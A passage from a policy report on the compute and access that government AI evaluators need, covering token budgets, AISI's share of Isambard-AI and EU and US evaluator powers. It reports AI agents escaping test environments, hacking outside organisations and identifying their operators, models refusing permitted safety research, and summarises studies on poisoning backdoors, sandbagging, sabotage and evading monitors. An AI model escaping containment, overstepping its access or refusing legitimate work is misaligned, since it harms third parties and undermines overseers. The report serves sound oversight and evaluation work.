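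| Inspecting or retraining a closed model | The developer's servers, or a secure machine holding a copy of the weights | The developer's consent, strong security and some chips |
| Testing an open-weight model | Any suitable computer | Chips |
| Training small models to study how faults arise | Any suitable computer | Chips, usually for longer |

### Closed models and the tester's own computers

Someone who tests a closed model has to supply only the test software and, if the model is working as an agent, the virtual machines it works on. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran hundreds of these machines at once on Microsoft's cloud, which cut their testing time from weeks to hours. Ordinary processors can handle most of this work, since the agents mainly run code or use a web browser.

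Tests of whether a model can do AI research are an exception, because the programs the model writes need their own AI chips. RE-Bench, a set of seven engineering problems from the nonprofit evaluator METR, allows the agent eight hours on one to six H100s for each problem. One pass through all seven takes 56 to 336 GPU-hours, according to the Hugging Face article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which each attempt gets 5 million tokens from the developer's servers and ten hours on one local A100.

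A public machine could easily supply those hours, but the tester would have to isolate the agent from other users' work. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during a safety test, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Inspecting a closed model's internal calculations or retraining it freely requires the weights. OpenAI used to sell a limited form of retraining as a service, but it no longer accepts new users for that service, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. Outside testers would need the developer to let them work on its servers or send them a copy of the weights.

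Chips are a minor obstacle to such work. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes and fit on six of Isambard-AI's 1,362 nodes. Security is a harder problem, because Isambard-AI has had more than 4,000 users and a developer is unlikely to put its most valuable property, the model's weights, on a machine that so many people share.

### The effect of a larger token budget

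Testers of AI agents usually cap the computing each attempt may use. The cap may be a time limit, a number of steps or a total number of tokens, including those the model reads, writes and uses for reasoning. If the model reaches the cap without an answer, the attempt counts as a failure.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated how much these caps affect results by raising the budget from low to high and recording the score along the way, which gave a curve for each model instead of a single number. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises this work.

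In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven sets of tasks. Each model made five separate attempts at every task under each set of rules, with each attempt capped at between 5 million and 100 million tokens. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the older part with the model's own summary. Models could also submit several answers, and in some runs the software told them whether each one was right.

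The clearest gains came in cybersecurity. The models AISI tested needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks (only about six of the 70 to 80 in the suite), and some of these took up to 50 million. A test with a lower cap would have recorded those six as beyond the models. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on the suite were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget didn't show their full ability.

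On two software benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Many evaluators already allow more than 1 million tokens on such tasks, however. McFadyen and colleagues compared their results with the largest budgets in common use, and on that basis the software gains nearly disappear:

| Benchmark | Subject | Largest budget in common use (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
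|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain by 10 or 11 points either way, and the mathematics set had only 12 problems. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code or trying an attack. A model giving medical advice gets no such feedback, which may be why HealthBench scores barely moved.

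Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared scores with token use on several public benchmarks. He also found that the gains from using more tokens levelled off in every period he examined, though generally at higher token counts in later periods. A token cap that was generous for 2024 models may therefore be too tight for 2026 models.

### Why a cap hides the longest tasks

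AISI also compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Token use rose roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

The Last Ones, one of AISI's exercises, is a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours to attack. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If token use rises in direct proportion to human time, that is roughly 1.5 million tokens for each hour of expert work. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would then stop any model, however able, on tasks that take an expert longer than about 100 minutes, while a cap of 50 million would stop it at about 33 hours. The lower cap removes successes only on longer tasks, because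 short tasks get a full attempt under either cap.

Evaluators often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon. AISI uses the longest task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, the estimated horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 2-hour estimate is close to the 100-minute cut-off in the rough calculation, which suggests that the token budget limited it more than the models' ability did.

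The cap also changes how fast AI seems to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, the horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days at the larger one. These are estimates from a fitted curve, and AISI warns that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Even so, a government that kept its old cap to make results comparable from year to year would underestimate how fast AI was improving.

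Time limits can mislead in the same way. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's models with two agent programs, Codex and Terminus-2. Codex scored much higher at the standard time limit, but most of its lead disappeared when the testers extended the limit up to 32-fold, because Terminus-2 was mainly slower. A tester with a slow connection to a developer's servers could similarly underestimate a model.

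The longest public test so far is MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* says that many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 a task, even for work that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a set of biology tools in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

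AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode and made progress that earlier models could not. Some of the original programs may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the results. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models succeeded on programs they didn't seem to have memorised.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two possible causes of the rising bills. Models may be using more compute on the same tasks, or they may be attempting larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. The second cause is harder for evaluators to avoid. More efficient models make each hour of work cheaper, but testing whether a model can work for a month still means paying for month-long attempts.

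### The price of 50 billion tokens

Testing a model on 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, would take up to 50 billion tokens.

Developers charge different prices for different kinds of token. An agent works in steps, and at each step the model receives the whole record of its work so far. To avoid processing the same text again each time, the developer stores the intermediate results and charges much less for text it has already processed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for new input, $40 for output and $0.20 for stored input. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $8 for new input, $40 for output and $0.40 for stored input.

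The bill therefore depends mostly on how much of the total is stored input. For example, if the agent reread 95,000 tokens, received 4,000 new ones and wrote 1,000 at each step, an attempt would last 500 steps.

| How the 50 billion tokens divide | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All stored input | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 95% stored input, 4% new input, 1% output | $45,500 | $55,000 |
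| All new input | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| All output | $2 million | $2 million |

The second row is the realistic one. It comes to about $50 for each full-length attempt, excluding small charges such as OpenAI's extra fee for storing text. This fits AISI's experience: *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The average is probably below $50 because many attempts ended early. At $10 each, the 1,000 attempts would cost $10,000.

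A training run of 10^26 operations costs around $225 million at the rates used earlier, about 4,000 times the $55,000 cost of testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if every token were an output token, the test would cost less than 1% as much as the training run.

Paying the public price doesn't always give the tester the model it wants to test. Anthropic's safeguards send many questions about hacking and biology to less capable models, and a team that needs the full model has to apply for approval. OpenAI sells a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, under a trusted-access scheme, and the realistic mix would cost $185,000 at that model's higher prices. Anthropic also keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default, which is a problem for a tester that wants to keep its questions secret.

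Rate limits can also slow an evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists limits for an earlier model, from 500,000 tokens a minute for new customers to 40 million for the largest. If stored input counts towards the limit, processing 50 billion tokens would take about 21 hours at the highest limit and 69 days at the lowest.

Testers of unreleased models often get less access than an ordinary large customer. Axios reports that they often share one connection with a usage cap, and that some now get days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that this happens because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers must stay on good terms with them. More public chips would not give testers more time with the models.

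### Bills that evaluators have published

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard provides the best-documented cost of a large evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web use and customer service, and paid about $40,000, or $1.84 an attempt. The attempts averaged about 115,000 tokens each, which is short by AISI's standards. They used 2.5 billion tokens in total, a twentieth of the 50 billion in the worked example.

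The leaderboard cost about $16 per million tokens to run, compared with roughly $1 in the example. This is partly because of the choice of models, since Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens at the time. In long attempts, models also reread more stored text, which lowers the average price per token.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) analyses a later version of the leaderboard and puts the typical cost of running one agent through eight of the benchmarks at about $800. The agent program matters as much as the model. Hugging Face reports that, on one set of web tasks, one combination of program and model cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while another cost $171 and got 42% right.

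Those bills mostly pay for a single attempt at each task, which is weak evidence because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. MirrorCode could cost even more. Its regular leaderboard gives each model three attempts at each of 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. If every attempt used its full budget, at about $1.10 per million tokens, evaluating one model would cost nearly $1 million.

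Cottier (2025) estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. He also pointed out that once a model has a given capability, its price falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. An expensive test today can therefore warn of a capability that many people will be able to afford next year. The same trend makes old tests cheap to repeat, but testers keep needing new and longer ones.

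Shortcuts help with routine comparisons. *PACE* (2026) describes a method that uses cheap test questions to predict a model's score on agent benchmarks, with an average error under 4 points and at less than 1% of the usual cost. Such a method relies on the link between cheap and expensive tests in existing models, so it may miss a new model's unusual ability. AISI is working on ways to forecast long runs from short ones, but it still uses very large budgets for its hardest tasks.

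### What public chips can serve

Public chips help most directly with tests of open-weight models, because the tester supplies the GPU-hours and the developer has no part in the test. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a model the size of the larger Apertus, with 70 billion weights, needs 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. If the chips reach 10% of their peak speed at 16-bit precision, a plausible rate for generating text, processing all 50 billion tokens in the earlier example would take about 20,000 GPU-hours. Storing the results for repeated text cuts the work to 5% of that, or about 1,000 GPU-hours, although the chips need extra memory to hold them.

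All the work listed below would fit within EuroHPC's largest Fast Lane grant, but the biggest jobs would exceed the limit on the UK's Gateway route:

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| One pass of RE-Bench, with a closed model directing the work | 56 to 336 |
| Stanford's HELM tests on one open-weight model, in 2022 | 540 to 4,200 |
| The 50-billion-token example on a model with 70 billion weights | About 1,000 to 20,000 |
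| One full training run in *Deep Ignorance* | About 15,600 |
| *The largest grant on the UK's Gateway route* | *10,000* |
| *The largest grant on EuroHPC's Fast Lane* | *50,000* |

The most capable open-weight models are larger than Apertus and would take more hours to evaluate, but a machine that can supply 48 million hours a year has plenty to spare.

Training small models to study faults takes more time, because the researcher has to train several versions, then test and compare them. Pythia, a family of open models for studying how training works, has 2,464 versions saved at different points in training, and Hugging Face cites an estimate that testing saved versions can take more computing than training the models did. No developer sells this kind of access to its own training runs, so a public machine may be the only place where an independent group can do the work at a useful scale.

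Public chips are of little use for questioning a closed model, because evaluators mainly need access to the model and money to pay for usage. None of the US programme's 1,360 newest university chips can run GPT-6.2 Astra, but the $1 million in credits that OpenAI offered as part of the programme for safety and related research would pay for about 18 rounds of the 50-billion-token test on that model.

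## The UK AI Security Institute's guaranteed share of public computing

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the only one of the three programmes that guarantees access to a named evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has its own access track, so it doesn't compete with scientists and start-ups for computing hours, and it decides how to use them. The government has been much less open about how many hours AISI gets.

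### From priority access to a dedicated track

The UK government announced £300 million for AIRR in November 2023, on the first day of the international AI safety summit it was hosting. This was three times what it had planned that spring. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* promised the Frontier AI Taskforce priority access. The Taskforce was a government team that had started work earlier that year on the risks of the most advanced models. It became the AI Safety Institute later that month, and ministers repeated the promise in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The government did not explain either time how much priority the institute would get over other users, or how many chips it could use at once.

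The Bristol team planned Isambard-AI with the institute in mind. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wrote in 2024 that safety research was a priority for AIRR because the government had announced the machine shortly before the summit. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, describe the login and security systems they built partly to meet the institute's requirements. Users need more than one proof of identity, their permissions expire, and staff can cut off suspicious users.

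The government sorts its sensitive information into three levels, and Isambard-AI handles only the lowest, called Official. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can test models on matters of national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. Unless the rules have changed since 2024, any test material classed as secret must be kept on other computers.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks (Kyle, 2025).

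The UK government went beyond priority access in its July 2025 roadmap. Action 5 of the ten-point plan guarantees "dedicated compute access" for AISI and the Sovereign AI unit, which invests in British start-ups. Most users apply through a general track or calls for scientific missions, but AISI and the unit each have a separate track and allocate its hours themselves. Ministers repeated the commitment to Parliament that month, as Parallel Parliament's *Monday 21st July 2025* (2025) records.

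None of AIRR's open routes gives priority to safety research, which has a guaranteed share only through AISI. Outside researchers who want a lot of computing time for safety work therefore have a strong reason to go to AISI.

The guarantee is government policy and is not set out in law, so a later government could easily drop it. It has survived one change of government. The Conservatives promised priority access, and Labour strengthened the promise.

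### What the £66 million and the £1.5 billion mean

AISI lists two large sums among its resources. The first is its own funding of £66 million a year, which has to pay for more than 100 technical staff, its policy and operations teams, its testing and its grants.

The second is "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the exascale supercomputing programme. The £1.5 billion is the value of the programmes, which AISI shares with thousands of other users. It is more than 20 times AISI's own budget, and AISI can't spend any of it.

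Much of the £1.5 billion is also for computers that don't exist yet. The exascale programme is the Edinburgh supercomputer, which the government planned to switch on in 2027. Isambard-AI and Zenith, the AIRR machines in service in late 2026, cost £261 million to buy, about a sixth of the total. AISI does not explain how it arrived at the £1.5 billion figure.

AISI's £66 million in funding is about $89 million at the exchange rate used earlier, or roughly what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in 20 hours. But one 50-billion-token test of GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $55,000, so running one every week for a year would cost $2.9 million, only about 3% of AISI's funding.

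### The unpublished size of the share

Neither Action 5 nor the roadmap's explanation of it gives a number of GPU-hours or a percentage of any machine, and AISI's description of its resources doesn't either. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, responded to the roadmap by asking for more detail on the new allocation system, including AISI's part in it.

In April 2026 an MP asked the government how much capacity Isambard-AI and Dawn had at three dates since July 2024. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the exchange, which was about the machines as a whole. Any published figure for AISI's share is hard to find.

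The published figures on who uses Isambard-AI give only a hint of how much AISI uses. Olson's breakdown assigns about three-quarters of the time to academic research and a quarter to companies, with no category for government laboratories. Either AISI's use is too small to affect these rounded figures, or the university counts its work as academic research, which is plausible because AISI often works with universities.

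The share's possible value can be estimated from rental prices. One per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum is about 480,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about £700,000 to rent at $2 an hour, or 1% of AISI's funding. A tenth of the machine would therefore be worth about £7 million a year. That would be a useful addition to AISI's budget, but far less than £1.5 billion.

Even 1% would be plenty for testing open-weight models. It would be enough to run the 50-billion-token test on a model with 70 billion weights at least 24 times a year.

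AISI has good reasons to keep its test plans secret, but publishing its total computing hours would reveal very little about them and would let outsiders check whether the government is keeping its promise. NSF already publishes the allocation of each NAIRR project.

### What has run on Isambard-AI

The best evidence of how the computing is used comes from research papers, which usually credit whoever supplied the computers. Most of the papers that credit Isambard are about training or changing models.

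In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an AISI-led team (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied how well language models change people's political opinions, using experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 models. The team credits Isambard-AI. They tried two ways of making a model more persuasive. One was to retrain it on about 9,000 conversations that had worked well. The other was to generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn and have a second model pick the most promising.

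Retraining made no clear difference. Having a model pick the replies increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points for the open-weight models, and made one with 8 billion weights at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. For the closed models, most of which the team could not retrain, it added only about 0.6 points. The study also depended on OpenAI, because the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o trained through the company's service.

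AISI's backdoor study with Anthropic, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), involved more training. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. At six operations per weight per token and Apertus's training speed, this would take about 225,000 GPU-hours, or half a per cent of Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

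The team credits the machine but does not say which experiments ran on it. AISI's lead researcher ran most of the smaller experiments, which continued the training of existing open models, so the 72 may have run on other computers.

For *Deep Ignorance*, a joint study with the nonprofit EleutherAI, Isambard ran only the tampering experiments, which tested whether further training could undo the effect of filtering dangerous text. The main training took place on another cluster, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the chips for developing the filters.

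AISI also shares its access with others. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, thank it for "granting access to the Isambard AI Compute Cluster". Most of them work at Geodesic Research, a nonprofit, with one co-author from AISI and one from OpenAI. They were addressing the problem that developers often train models on imperfect data, and a model that learns one bad habit this way may start to misbehave more widely.

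The researchers invented a word and added it to the vocabulary of an open model with 120 billion weights. They trained the model on about 300 million tokens of text explaining that AIs may behave badly only where the word appears. Next they trained it to give dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, always with the word in its instructions. When tested without the word, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but had not been trained on the explanations.

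The protection was fragile. When the researchers told the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented word, the rate went back up to 51%. The method did not work on a smaller model from the same family. A simpler technique, telling the model during training that it was supposed to give harmful advice, worked better. An outsider could not run this experiment on a closed model.

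A project with an AISI co-author didn't necessarily use AISI's hours. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Geodesic's earlier study of how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, also had an AISI co-author, but the team thanks the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing for access. Adding stories of well-behaved AI to the training data cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The models had only 6.9 billion weights, a size the researchers chose so that they could train several versions.

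The government's roadmap lists the purposes of AISI's track as evaluating models, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and analysing the risks of frontier AI. The published AISI research that credits Isambard-AI is mostly about how training shapes a model, though AISI may well do some of the listed work there without writing about it.

### Where the tests of closed models run

Some websites claim more than the evidence supports. AI Tech Connect's *AISI on Isambard-AI* calls the machine AISI's "primary evaluation rig" and cites AISI's research on whether AI models would sabotage safety work. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which describes such tests, never mentions Isambard-AI, and its method needs hardly any AI chips of its own.

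They tested three of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with a task it could quietly do badly. One of the Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, also ran every test, simulating the users and the tools' output. An AI grader searched the transcripts for signs of sabotage, and people checked a sample of what it flagged. They found no sabotage, although the two newest Claude models often refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate.

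All four models were closed, so they ran on servers belonging to the developers or their cloud partners. AISI could read the full written reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, but this result means little because the team could see less of what it wrote. In one comparison the researchers had to replace the pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 with the released one because of "availability issues". More hours on Isambard-AI would not have solved either problem.

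AISI tests agents on its own research platform. In July 2026, AISI's blog described engineers using frontier models to search the platform for mistakes in its cloud settings, so at least part of it is in the cloud. In April, an agent in an AISI sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, worked out which organisation was running it and identified one of the staff.

Later in 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it reported on the security changes it had made. A university supercomputer with thousands of users would be a poor place to run such tests, even if it had spare chips.

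AISI also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project, which has several other backers, had £27 million in total when it announced its first 60 projects in February 2026, an average of £450,000 a project. A team that spent a third of an average grant on renting chips at $2 an hour would get about 100,000 GPU-hours, ten times the limit on AIRR's Gateway route.

### Access by agreement

AISI gets its access to unreleased models from the companies that develop them. In 2023 the leading developers pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems, and DSIT planned to ask them to do the same for the new institute. The founding paper gave the institute no power to require access. DSIT said that the institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any model safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

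The arrangement has stayed voluntary, which is how AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025. AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind that December, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft covering tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

These agreements have given AISI access that few outsiders get. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, under an agreement between the two institutes to test models jointly and share access to them. By July 2026 AISI staff were also attacking the monitoring systems that frontier developers use internally to catch misbehaving models, which requires the developers' help no matter how many chips a tester has.

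The drawback is that a company can offer less whenever it likes. It can do so without breaking an agreement, as with the shorter testing periods that Axios reported.

The reserved share makes AISI more independent in its other work. It can test or retrain an open-weight model without asking the developer. It doesn't have to describe its plans to competing applicants, as users of AIRR's Open Access route do, or wait for the next call to open. It can also train models with known faults and check whether its tests find them, which nobody can do with a closed model whose faults are unknown. In related work, AISI compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly in a test.

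Better methods should also improve AISI's tests of closed models, but they don't give it a right of access to them. If a company ended its agreement with AISI, the institute would keep its hours on Isambard-AI but could test that company's models only after release, as an ordinary customer.

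## How the EU and US government evaluators get their computing

The European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rely mainly on the developers they test and on cloud servers for computing. The published access rules of the EU and US compute programmes don't mention a reserved share for either body. The AI Office can order a frontier developer to open a model for testing, while CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) rely on companies' consent.

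### What Article 92 allows

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the new powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

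The power to test models comes from Article 92 of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92*. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member countries. It can then evaluate a model for one of two reasons:

- It wants to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, and the documents it obtained under Article 91 are not enough to tell.
- It wants to investigate large-scale risks from one of the most capable models, for instance after a formal alert from its scientific panel.

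The Commission can request access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which software uses to send the model questions, or through other technical means, including source code. Its request must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access the European Commission can request. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Beyond API access, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, the means to inspect and change the system while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

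Two of the provisions deal with problems that other testers face. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot record the test questions. It can also set a minimum speed for the connection. Finishing the 50-billion-token test described earlier within a week would take about 5 million tokens a minute, ten times OpenAI's limit for new customers. The Commission could demand that rate, and the developer would have to provide the chips. The regulation does not specify who pays for them.

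The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments from July 2026, left Article 92 unchanged. Among other changes affecting the Office, it requires that the Office receive "adequate resources" to enforce the Act, but only as far as the EU's budget procedure allows. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, does not give an amount or mention computing.

The package also gave the Office more power over products built on the models. The original Act already let it supervise AI systems whose developer had also made the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75* makes the Office the sole supervisor of most of these systems, including those where the system's developer and the model's developer belong to the same corporate group. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can recover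 the full cost of its enforcement work from a company whose system breaks the rules, which could presumably include the computing used in its tests.

### The first months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about how they handle large-scale risks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

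The requests became more urgent that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Office had sent requests to both companies after judging the documents they volunteered insufficient. If their formal answers also fall short, the Office will have met the condition in Article 92 for testing the models itself.

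None of these accounts mentions an Article 92 evaluation, so the Office may not yet have run one. The Commission has still threatened stronger measures. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. Both took place during testing, and lawyers told the press that the Act's research exemption puts such work outside the Office's authority. If they are right, the Office may be able to demand a model once it is on the European market but not while the developer is testing it. The Commission has not accepted that reading, and in its requests it asks about security during testing, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

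### Staff, scientific panel and contractors

In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more people for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. AISI, which has no enforcement duties, has more than 100 technical staff.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. They serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in universities, according to the European Commission. The panel can also send the Office the formal alert that justifies an evaluation. It held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but the Commission did not mention an alert in its account of the meeting.

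One panel member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also the Office's lead scientific adviser, and his work includes model testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

Outside contractors build many of the tests. The Office put this work out to tender in 2025 with a budget of €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the tender notice, divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular dangers:

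- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyber-attacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- wider harms to society

For these, contractors work out how a model could cause harm and set thresholds for concern. They also write new tests that only the Commission may use and, on request, carry out complex evaluations such as uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task. The sixth lot pays for software that runs tests of AI agents.

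Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access to models is necessary but not enough, because developers still decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose those decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices. Private tests and thresholds partly answer her criticism by giving the EU AI Office its own standard to measure models against, but they don't show how a developer reached its decisions.

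The CBRN lot had a budget of €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, won the contract. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors, and gives the term as three years. If the contract matched the budget, the six organisations would receive an average of €100,000 a year each, roughly the cost of one experienced researcher.

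The same contract has to cover some computing. At public prices, the whole €1.8 million would pay for about 37 of the 50-billion-token tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, with nothing left for salaries. The Commission could require free access under Article 92, but only in a formal evaluation. Contractors still developing a test may have to pay like any other customer.

There are few possible contractors, and they often have more than one role. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, sits on the scientific panel. SaferAI, one of the contractors that would help the Commission use its new powers, also helped organise a public letter urging it to use them with confidence. The Commission requires experts it appoints for an evaluation to declare their interests, and it must consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert, but an objection can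 end the appointment only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

For high-risk AI systems that it supervises and that need outside approval before sale, the Office must hand the testing to notified bodies, which are organisations that governments authorise to check products. The company selling the system pays these bodies directly.

### The Office's computers and the AI Factories

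A closed model normally runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud partner, even when the Commission is testing it. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the frontier developers.

The Commission's right to request a model's weights could in principle let it run a closed model outside the developer's systems. It would need a secure computer to do so, and the AI Factories have too many users to be secure enough, as does Isambard-AI in the UK.

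The notice for the sixth lot includes "Cloud infrastructure support" for tests of agents, which suggests commercial or Commission-run cloud servers rather than a supercomputer. The notice does not name a supplier. If the cloud company also hosts a frontier developer's models, the Office would depend on one of that developer's partners, much as a tester at a gigafactory might.

The Office would need many chips of its own only for open-weight models. Article 92, the implementing regulation, the tender notice and EuroHPC's priority rules do not give it any right to time on the AI Factories. It would have to apply as a public body or ask EuroHPC's board, on which the Commission has a seat, for a reserved share.

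Having no reserved share costs the Office little as long as it only wants to run models. Renting the chips for the 50-billion-token test on a model with 70 billion weights would cost $2,000 to $40,000 at $2 an hour. Even the higher figure is less than the same test would cost on GPT-6.2 Astra. A reserved share would matter more if the Office wanted to train models with known faults to check its own tests, as AISI can on Isambard-AI.

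### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a narrower focus on national security and American competitiveness.

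Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. Its tasks include:

- making voluntary agreements with developers
- leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons
- assessing foreign AI systems

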